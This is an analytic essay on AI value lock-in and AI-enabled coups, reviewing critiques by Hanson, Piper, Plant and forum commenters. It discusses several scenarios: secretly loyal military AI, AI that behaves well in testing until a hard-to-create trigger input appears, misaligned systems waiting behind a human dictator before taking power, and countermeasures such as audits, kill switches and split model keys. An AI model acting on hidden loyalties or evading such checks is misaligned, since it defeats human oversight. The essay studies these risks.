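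Robin Hanson directed his objection at MacAskill's book, which he reviewed two months before the report appeared on the forum. MacAskill had argued that AGI could hold values fixed because it is potentially immortal. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that immortality is far from enough, since firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely and their values still often change a great deal. Software does not die either, but people keep changing it and it "consistently rots". He also doubted that AGIs will keep their values in a separate module that learning leaves untouched.

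This objection weakens the book more than the report. Finnveden told another commenter, Jim Buhler, that a separate file of values would make the problem easy, since an institution could store redundant copies of it. He had written mostly with the harder case in mind, where no such file exists. The comparison with software is also imperfect. A program that nobody edits stays the same, and it usually stops working because the systems around it have changed. An institution that controlled those systems could keep the program running.

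Hanson has a point that keeping the whole world the same would mean stagnation. An AI that has learned nothing for ten thousand years may not understand the case in front of it, and one that has learned enough to understand may no longer have its original goals. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest three signs that an AI has drifted: its wishes plainly contradict the original values; a less-informed copy, after hearing a fair summary of what the AI now wants, is sure that the AI has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken; or the AI's verdict depends on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. None of these tests would catch Wei Dai's case if the flawed argument persuaded every copy, whatever order it heard the evidence in.

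A disloyal AI could also go undetected in testing. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that testers cannot produce every input, so an AI could behave well until it saw one that is easy to recognise but very hard to create, such as the factors of an enormous number. They would supervise the AI whenever such an input appeared, and would also inspect its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI transparent enough to inspect. That judgement is reasonable, but the feasibility of faithful lock-in over very long periods depends on its being correct.

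### Dominance

Hanson's larger complaint on Overcoming Bias is that MacAskill confuses two ways values might stop changing. A power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any deviation, or competition might gradually make the fittest values the most common, with nobody in charge. MacAskill's dramatic claims about the coming century require a takeover, and Hanson finds only one scenario in the book that could produce it. In that scenario, called "foom" and associated with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single AI improves so quickly that it soon surpasses all of humanity. Hanson has long doubted that AI will advance so abruptly. MacAskill says that slower scenarios with many AIs are also dangerous, but in Hanson's view he does not show how they would lead to one power ruling forever.

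Finnveden and colleagues' argument does not depend on foom, because they assume that most of the world's major powers agree to create the institution. Hanson's doubts therefore do not refute their conditional claim, but they are relevant to how likely anyone is to meet the condition. Finnveden and colleagues think disagreement between powers is a much bigger obstacle than expense. They speculate that AI could help, because rivals could design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems the force to uphold it.

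*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the report as the best extended discussion of lock-in and argues that explosive growth may make global government more likely. But it also points out that AI might let a country commit itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if doing so would greatly harm it. This could make global government less likely, because a small state with such a commitment would be very hard to absorb.

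*Will humanity choose its future?* (Assadi, 2025) discusses the competitive path that Hanson distinguished from takeover, in which competition between groups can push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as happened with the rise of agriculture. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between many parties or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle prevent this, and that it is hard to see what else could. MacAskill's later argument from defence-dominance, which *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) also uses, does not require a single ruler. Hanson's objection is therefore much weaker against MacAskill's recent work than against the book, provided that defence in space is easier than attack.

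The premises about drift and dominance also conflict to some extent. Finnveden and colleagues concede that an AI would struggle to monitor a much more capable one, because it might not understand what the other was doing. They say the institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI, possibly by banning anything better. So an institution that freezes its own AIs to prevent drift also has to stop everyone else from building better ones. One well-hidden laboratory could then be a serious threat, so the institution might need more surveillance than the minimum Finnveden and colleagues describe.

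Hanson also expects any power that dominates Earth to face alien competitors in about a billion years, so he doesn't think "forever" is at issue. The report already makes an exception for aliens, and its definition of lock-in requires only millions of years. It also describes how lock-in might survive contact with aliens if nobody can successfully attack occupied territory, since each civilisation would then keep what it has. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will make all but a few dozen nearby galaxies unreachable, and an institution that controlled its own cluster by then would never face outside interference again. Hanson's objection therefore counts against eternal lock-in but does little to make a regime that lasts a hundred million years less worrying.

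### Early plasticity, later rigidity

The philosopher Eric Schliesser, in his Crooked Timber series on *What We Owe the Future*, called the book's historical claim of early plasticity and later rigidity contentious, but the report does not need that claim. Schliesser (2023) explains in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* that most of his remaining objections concern either metaethical disagreements that specialists already know well or how to think about genuine uncertainty.

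Two other reviewers give more specific reasons to doubt the historical evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper (Piper, in a review also titled *What We Owe The Future*) asks what share of the people who tried to shape the distant future succeeded, and how many founded institutions that survived but came to hold quite different values. The founders of the United States seem to have succeeded, but other people founded governments with similar intentions and failed. MacAskill chose cases in which values lasted, which shows that persistence is possible but not how common it is.

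The philosopher Michael Plant objects in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (Plant, 2023) that none of the book's examples convincingly meets MacAskill's own standards for lasting influence. He makes the generous assumption that the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner than it would have ended without them. That would be a magnificent achievement, but it would be little evidence of influence over a million years. He thinks MacAskill's appeal to AGI "sounds worryingly like special pleading", since people always think their own time is special, and notes that MacAskill has argued elsewhere against the idea that the present is a pivotal period.

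Plant allows that past failures would matter less if someone could identify what is different now. Finnveden and colleagues try to do this by arguing that AGI could remove the usual causes of a regime's collapse. Their argument answers Plant better than the book's history does. Plant also concedes that AGI had come to seem "a very present concern" after the release of GPT-4, so the charge of special pleading applies less to AGI than to claims about a pivotal century in general.

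The report also contains an argument for eventual rigidity that does not rely on past examples. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the probability that the society has not entered such a state after 50,000 years is about $0.9999^{50{,}000}$, or 0.7%. The argument assumes that such states exist and that the yearly chance does not fall towards zero as people learn to avoid them. It also gives no reason to expect lock-in this century, which is the claim that makes the book urgent.

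### Priority

Plant had already commented on the report itself, after skimming it. He saw a tension between its concern that people will use aligned AI to lock in their values and the common view among people worried about AI that alignment will fail. It also seemed to him that restarting an AI to prevent drift was at odds with the claim that people will be unable to switch such systems off.

Finnveden replied that the report says only that alignment is probably solvable given enough time and effort, and that many pessimists agree. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who thinks that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Yudkowsky fears that people will have to succeed on the first critical try without such a textbook. Finnveden's reply fully answers the charge of inconsistency, but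 it does not show that lock-in by humans deserves much attention, because that depends on how likely people are to solve alignment in time.

Piper argues, in response to MacAskill's book, that if people are likely to fail at setting AI goals at all, improving human values is not a longtermist priority, because those values will not steer the future. In a footnote, MacAskill puts the chance of losing control of the future to AI systems this century at around 3%, but most longtermists think it is substantially higher. As Piper describes their view, current training methods produce goals that developers did not choose and cannot evaluate. Van der Merwe and Stafforini took this to be the main disagreement between longtermists who liked the book and those who had major reservations.

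The disagreement over probabilities does not by itself settle which work should take priority. If the chance of losing control is 50% instead of 3%, the chance that human values steer the future falls from 97% to 50%, which roughly halves the expected benefit of improving those values. To conclude that such work is not a priority, Piper also needs to show that work on AI control or on preventing extinction would achieve much more for the same effort. Her argument for this is that people can invent better protective equipment or monitor wastewater for new diseases and see within years whether they are making progress, while nobody can easily check whether a change in values will last for millennia.

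MacAskill and Assadi respond that the broader view, on which preventing existential catastrophe should override everything else, assumes almost all futures are either close to the best possible or nearly worthless. If space could be divided among value systems in many proportions, there would be many futures in between, and changing the proportions could matter a great deal. This is a good reason not to ignore lock-in by humans, but it does not show that anyone knows how to influence the outcome, which was Piper's more basic complaint.

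### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill accepts the lock-in paradox, which is that preventing a thorough lock-in requires a smaller one, because he does not think options will stay open by themselves. He argues that without restrictions, the ideologies that produce the most military power and try to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress all the others. His remedy therefore includes international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market.

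Hanson thinks this remedy could itself cause lock-in, because a central power or "global mob" strong enough to protect a long reflection and limit competition between nations would also be strong enough to fix values permanently. He writes on Overcoming Bias that competition may eventually make values converge anyway, but he guesses that they will converge much faster if people empower central bodies to regulate competition. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past. The philosopher Peter Wolfendale makes a related criticism in his review, *The Weight of Forever*, arguing that the book has no working theory of power, including how people who hold power can resist its corrupting influence.

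Philosophers have also questioned whether the protected values would survive. Wolfendale compares the lock-in paradox to the paradox of tolerance, the problem of how far a tolerant society can tolerate the intolerant. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) argue that a society that locks in tolerance gives intolerant movements room to grow, and that one of them might win and impose a more complete lock-in. They also doubt that longtermism could become a locked-in value, because people care most about themselves, those close to them and the near future. They think changing this would require moral enhancement, possibly by biological means.

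Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that is stable against all but a few sources of change that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Loyal AI systems could stop a coup or a revolution while leaving people free to vote for change. This partly answers Persson and Savulescu, since an intolerant movement could no longer seize power by force. The movement could still win an election, so the AIs would also have to stop an elected majority from abolishing later elections.

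Hanson's objection is harder to answer this way, because the same AI systems would make a central power far more secure. They would protect voting only if their original instructions required it and nobody could later change those instructions in secret. Hanson was criticising MacAskill's 2022 book when he wrote that MacAskill "doesn't even consider" the risk from his own proposals. MacAskill acknowledged a similar risk in 2025 and proposed expiry dates for new institutions. These would limit the damage from a bad design, but only if other people could force whoever held power at the end of the term to give it up.

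## How the coup argument spread and was disputed

Davidson and colleagues announced "AI-Enabled Coups" on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 April 2025, where the post scored 124, somewhat less than the lock-in report. Davidson had already recorded an interview about it with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers where they can do a lot of good. In August he discussed the argument again on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, in episode *46* (2025).

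In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why a small part of an army can be enough for a coup. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. They seize the radio station, or they call the generals together, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and let each general take the others' silence for agreement. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that only 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

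Davidson thinks the same could be true of an automated army. If 10% of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. So building military AI that merely refuses to join a coup may not help much. Some of the systems would have to resist the coup, which requires someone to specify in advance which side is lawful.

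MacAskill cited the report within four months, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), for the risk that democracies turn autocratic. He adds that existing autocracies could use AI to entrench themselves and that one of them could come to dominate the world, two risks the report does not focus on. To counter these, he suggests export controls, better protection against the theft of AI models, and communication tools that are hard to censor, though he warns that some such measures could feed an arms race. The coup report's safeguards depend on a government or company that wants to prevent a coup, so they would do little where the government is already autocratic.

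The most prominent endorsement came from 80,000 Hours, which publishes profiles of the problems it considers most pressing. It lists extreme power concentration second among its core problems, after power-seeking AI systems and ahead of engineered pandemics. Hadshar, a co-author of the coup report, published the profile in April 2025 and updated it that December. In it, Hadshar recommends both of Finnveden's reports as further reading and repeats the lock-in argument that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values permanently.

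Most of this uptake comes from a small group of colleagues. Davidson gave the interviews, Hadshar wrote the profile, and MacAskill works with both of them at Forethought. The new 80,000 Hours ranking is better evidence that the argument persuaded other people, because it was another organisation's decision. According to Forethought's fundraising page, *Donate*, 80,000 Hours said Forethought's research was one of the main influences on the ranking.

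On the same page, Forethought says that its research has fed into AI companies' plans and that it advises staff at leading AI companies on some of the risks it has highlighted. Zach Freitas-Groff of the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy says there that Forethought is influencing how AI labs think about AI-enabled coups, and Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, singles out the coup report for praise. None of them names a rule or policy that changed because of the report. Forethought's researchers also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by 33 countries and several intergovernmental bodies, but Forethought does not say that the coup argument shaped the text.

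Others have reached similar concerns through different arguments. Hadshar's profile draws on Jan Kulveit and colleagues' work on "gradual disempowerment" and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's "intelligence curse", both of which address what happens to people once the economy no longer needs their labour. In February 2026 MacAskill mentioned a reported dispute between the US government and Anthropic over military and national security work that its model Claude would not do. The coup report recommends that companies put limits of this general kind into government contracts, but the dispute is not evidence that anyone was following the report.

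### From coups to gradual concentration

Hadshar's profile covers much more than coups. She worries about any path by which a handful of people end up making all the important decisions about the future. She describes three kinds of process that could combine to produce this: power grabs, including the coups in the earlier report; economic forces; and what she calls epistemic interference, meaning damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and to act together.

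The economic part of the argument starts from governments' current need for healthy, educated citizens, who work and pay taxes and can also strike. About half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI did most of that work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose its selfish reason to look after everyone else. Money would also buy power more easily. A billionaire today has to find willing people with the right skills, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in a later interview that the same billionaire could instead pay for more copies of the AI, at least until computing power ran short.

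In an extreme case, one country or company might outgrow the rest of the world combined. Hadshar says it would have to stop its technology from spreading and start with more than half of world GDP, whereas no country now has more than a quarter. It would also have to grow much faster than everyone else. To get from half of world output to 99%, it has to grow 99-fold relative to the rest of the world. With a continuous growth advantage of $g$ per year, that takes $\ln(99)/g$ years, which is about 46 years if the advantage is 10 percentage points and under five if it is 100. So this route is a serious near-term concern only if AI causes explosive growth. Hadshar calls all the economic routes quite speculative.

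Epistemic interference could be deliberate, as when a company uses AI to lobby each member of a legislature individually. It could also be unintended. If people come to rely on AI advisers to follow events, and their advice slightly favours the companies that built them, public opinion might shift in those companies' favour. Hadshar considers epistemic interference the least studied of the three processes.

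She described a possible result to Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours in December 2025. In this scenario, there has been no coup, the United States still holds elections, and nobody has lost the vote. Parties use AI systems made by large technology companies to help choose candidates, and the systems favour candidates the companies like. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best handouts, and they are fairly content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

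One objection is that almost everyone would lose from such a concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, so they would join forces to stop it. Hadshar agrees that nearly everyone has an interest in preventing it and counts this as a reason for hope. But she thinks people may not notice in time, because events move too fast or because those gaining power hide what they are doing. By the time they do notice, AI may have replaced their labour, so they could not resist by refusing to work. She also doubts that checks and balances that developed over centuries, at human speed, will keep working when one side has a vast AI workforce.

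Qureshi asked why people would trust AI systems they knew might be biased. Hadshar answered that people believe much of what they read on the internet, and that there may be so much information that they have to use AI to filter it. If the bias were blatant, people might stop using the systems, which would avoid some of the worst outcomes. She is more concerned about bias too mild to drive people away, especially if it affects journalists or the Supreme Court.

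This is a good answer for the general public. It is weaker for rival companies and governments, which would have their own advanced AI and good reason to watch each other. Hadshar's scenario requires a small set of organisations to get well ahead of everyone else. She accepts that this might not happen, for instance if AI systems that improve AI give only a modest boost. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that the best guess of Davidson and others was perhaps five years' worth of AI progress in one year, with a 10–20% chance of a much larger leap. He added that other states are now more likely to see such a leap coming and to act before one party gets far ahead.

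The broader concern is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on robot soldiers or on anyone plotting. It is also harder to work on, because auditors can look for a secret loyalty but have no comparable test for whether elections have stopped mattering. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem. 80,000 Hours gives it the highest priority rating but advises most readers to keep it in mind for now and not to work on it directly.

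### A coalition of democracies

Davidson and colleagues advised against a single centralised AI project unless other risks made it necessary. MacAskill has since explored what such a project should look like if several countries ran it together. He set out a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) and defended the idea in the 80,000 Hours interview the following month.

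MacAskill mainly compares the coalition with a project run by the United States alone. He thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian while it develops superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but that five democracies are unlikely to all do so. If each had an independent 20% chance, the chance of all five becoming authoritarian would be about 1 in 3,000. The chances would not be independent, since the same technology would put pressure on all five at once. But MacAskill also expects the coalition to make each member safer, because the members would have to agree on the AI's values and rules, and each would want a rule against helping another member's leader become a dictator.

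The proposed founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other founders 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, including the AI's goals and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With those nine founders, the United States would need at least five of the others to agree.

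The United States could therefore settle everyday matters alone, and the chance that it turns authoritarian is more important than the chance that all the members do. MacAskill includes physical safeguards for that case. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, every founder's leadership would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, so that running it would require two-thirds of them. These safeguards would work only if an American government that had decided to seize the project could not first disable the switches or copy the model.

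Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, said that some people on Twitter had found the plan for an international project dystopian, and he asked how it fitted with Forethought's warnings about concentrated power. MacAskill admitted a "huge tension" and called this the main worry about such a project. In the January note he tentatively called an international project the best feasible option, but in February he said he was more agnostic about whether it would be better than regulated private development. He is confident only that it would be better than a purely American project. Wiblin's summary of the interview likewise describes it as safer than a project run by the United States alone, but not necessarily ideal. MacAskill does not plan to take this line of research further.

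His argument is fairly convincing if governments will take over AI development anyway. It gives much less reason to create a monopoly if several companies are still competing. Hanson's warning that a central power can itself cause lock-in also applies to the coalition.

### Human takeover as the lesser evil

Most of the sharper criticism of the coup report came in comments on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Davidson had written in a footnote to the announcement that even if human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, the case for working on coup risk is strong because so few people do. One commenter replied that this does not follow, arguing that the race between developers causes most of the risk of AI takeover, so a coup that ended the race "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity".

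Suppose that a future without any takeover is worth 100%, that AI takeover loses all of that value, and that human takeover loses 10% of it. If the risk of AI takeover is 30%, carrying on without a coup is worth 70% on average, while a coup that removed the risk would be worth 90%. If the risk is 5%, carrying on is worth 95% and the coup makes things worse. The two options are equally good when the risk is 10%. A second commenter thought that most people who have considered AI risk carefully would put it higher.

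Few people work on preventing coups, which is a reason to expect extra work to have a large effect. This does not help Davidson here, because a large effect would be bad if preventing coups were harmful on balance.

The calculation assumes that the coup removes the risk completely. Write $p$ for the chance of AI takeover without a coup, $d$ for the share of value that human takeover loses, and $r$ for the chance that AI takes over anyway, during the coup or after it. The coup is better only if

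$$(1-d)(1-r) > 1-p.$$

With $d = 10\%$ and $p = 30\%$, $r$ has to be below about 22% for a coup to be worthwhile, so a coup that cut the risk of AI takeover from 30% to 25% would still be worse than no coup.

A reply in the Davidson and colleagues discussion gives a reason to expect that $r$ would be high for anyone attempting a coup. The leader has to trust AI systems to seize power and can't easily have people check them, because most people would oppose the plan. This gives misaligned systems an excellent opportunity to keep the power for themselves. If they hand it to the leader instead, that is evidence that alignment was going well, so coups would succeed mostly in worlds where AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

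Suppose, for example, that there is a 70% chance that the AI systems are aligned. Aligned systems give the leader power in 90% of attempts, while misaligned ones do so in 10%, because they prefer to wait. If the leader gains power, the chance that the systems are aligned rises from 70% to about 95%. The worlds where the coup succeeds would have been worth about 95% without it, but are worth at most 90% with it, or about 86% if the misaligned systems later take over.

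Another commenter found this evidence weak, and argued that misaligned AI might keep using a human leader long after the coup, which in the example would mean a figure well above 10%. The race with other countries would also continue. And a world that had let a coup happen, when almost nobody wanted one and there were practical ways to prevent it, had probably neglected basic alignment work too. The first respondent answered that a country with a big lead could probably end the international race as well, but accepted that this would not hold if the race were close. What a successful coup is evidence of therefore remains uncertain, but the original objection still fails, because the coup has not prevented AI takeover if misaligned systems are merely waiting behind the leader.

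The 10% figure was also a concession for the sake of argument. Davidson has argued elsewhere that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover. If so, no level of AI risk would justify preferring human takeover. MacAskill's view that would-be dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic supports this argument.

Another reply looks at what people would do to prevent coups, rather than at which kind of takeover is worse. Audits for hidden goals catch loyalties that a person has planted as well as goals that an AI has developed on its own. Security against tampering and clear rules for military AI also reduce both risks. Misaligned AI might gain power by offering it to ambitious people, much as the conquistadors exploited local rivalries. This is harder if nobody can seize power illegally. The writer was less sure about openness over AI capabilities, which could hold back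 a developer that deserved to win. The writer also guessed that a single central project would make AI takeover less likely but human takeover more likely.

This is the best of the replies, because most of the recommended measures are worth taking whichever risk is greater. Hadshar reaches a similar view in the profile, though she says it is unclear whether concentrated power would on balance raise or lower the other risks from AI. The objection still applies to centralisation, where a reader who thinks AI takeover is very likely could reasonably disagree with Davidson and colleagues.

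### Ways the remedies could go wrong

Another LessWrong commenter worried that a cynical leader might respond to the warning by putting allies in charge of AI companies, or by racing faster against China, to make sure that the right side carried out any coup. Someone replied that this is just "doing a coup before someone else does". Others pointed out that very few people could succeed at it and that allies often turn on each other, so almost everyone would do better to cooperate on preventing coups. One of them noted, though, that the Cold War superpowers kept installing dictators whose loyalty was doubtful.

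Hadshar says that publicising the risk could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power, and that a safeguard against one group may strengthen another. For example, government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a chief executive harder but a coup by officials easier. Similarly, a well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to disable its systems if a government misused them, and an audit for secret loyalties would remove it. She recommends less adversarial language, and favours work on safeguards over detailed descriptions of how to seize power. The coup report contains many such descriptions, although its authors could hardly have argued for safeguards without describing the threats.

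Outside hackers are a smaller problem for the report. A commenter feared that someone outside the small group in charge could control the AI by impersonating a trusted official or secretly altering the training code. Davidson and colleagues already recommend security strong enough to stop a company's own executives, and much of it should stop outsiders too. Hadshar lists hacking as a separate route to a military coup. She also notes that tighter security slows the spread of AI capabilities, which concentrates power somewhat, but she expects the overall effect to be good.

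Commenters also disagreed about the more basic question of whether AI should have values of its own. One suggested that companies should never train a model that simply obeys, since a model with some idea of its proper purpose could refuse to help a usurper. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Otto objected that giving AI its own values seems irreversible, and said he did not trust anyone to choose them wisely. A similar comment on LessWrong adds that such an AI might have to take over to enforce its values on people who disagree, so a safeguard against one person's lock-in could itself cause lock-in.

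Refusing to help with a coup requires much less than a complete set of values, and companies already train models to refuse some requests. But as one reply pointed out, a highly capable AI that has to defend its purpose against clever manipulation will need to understand that purpose more richly, so the distinction may not last. MacAskill suggested a compromise in his February 2026 interview. Models used by the public and governments could have some broadly acceptable values, while those a company uses internally, including to build its next models, would only follow instructions. The company would log everything its staff asked the internal models to do. This arrangement keeps the most sensitive systems correctable, but it also makes them the most useful ones for a chief executive who wants to plant a secret loyalty, so someone the chief executive could not dismiss would need access to the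 logs.
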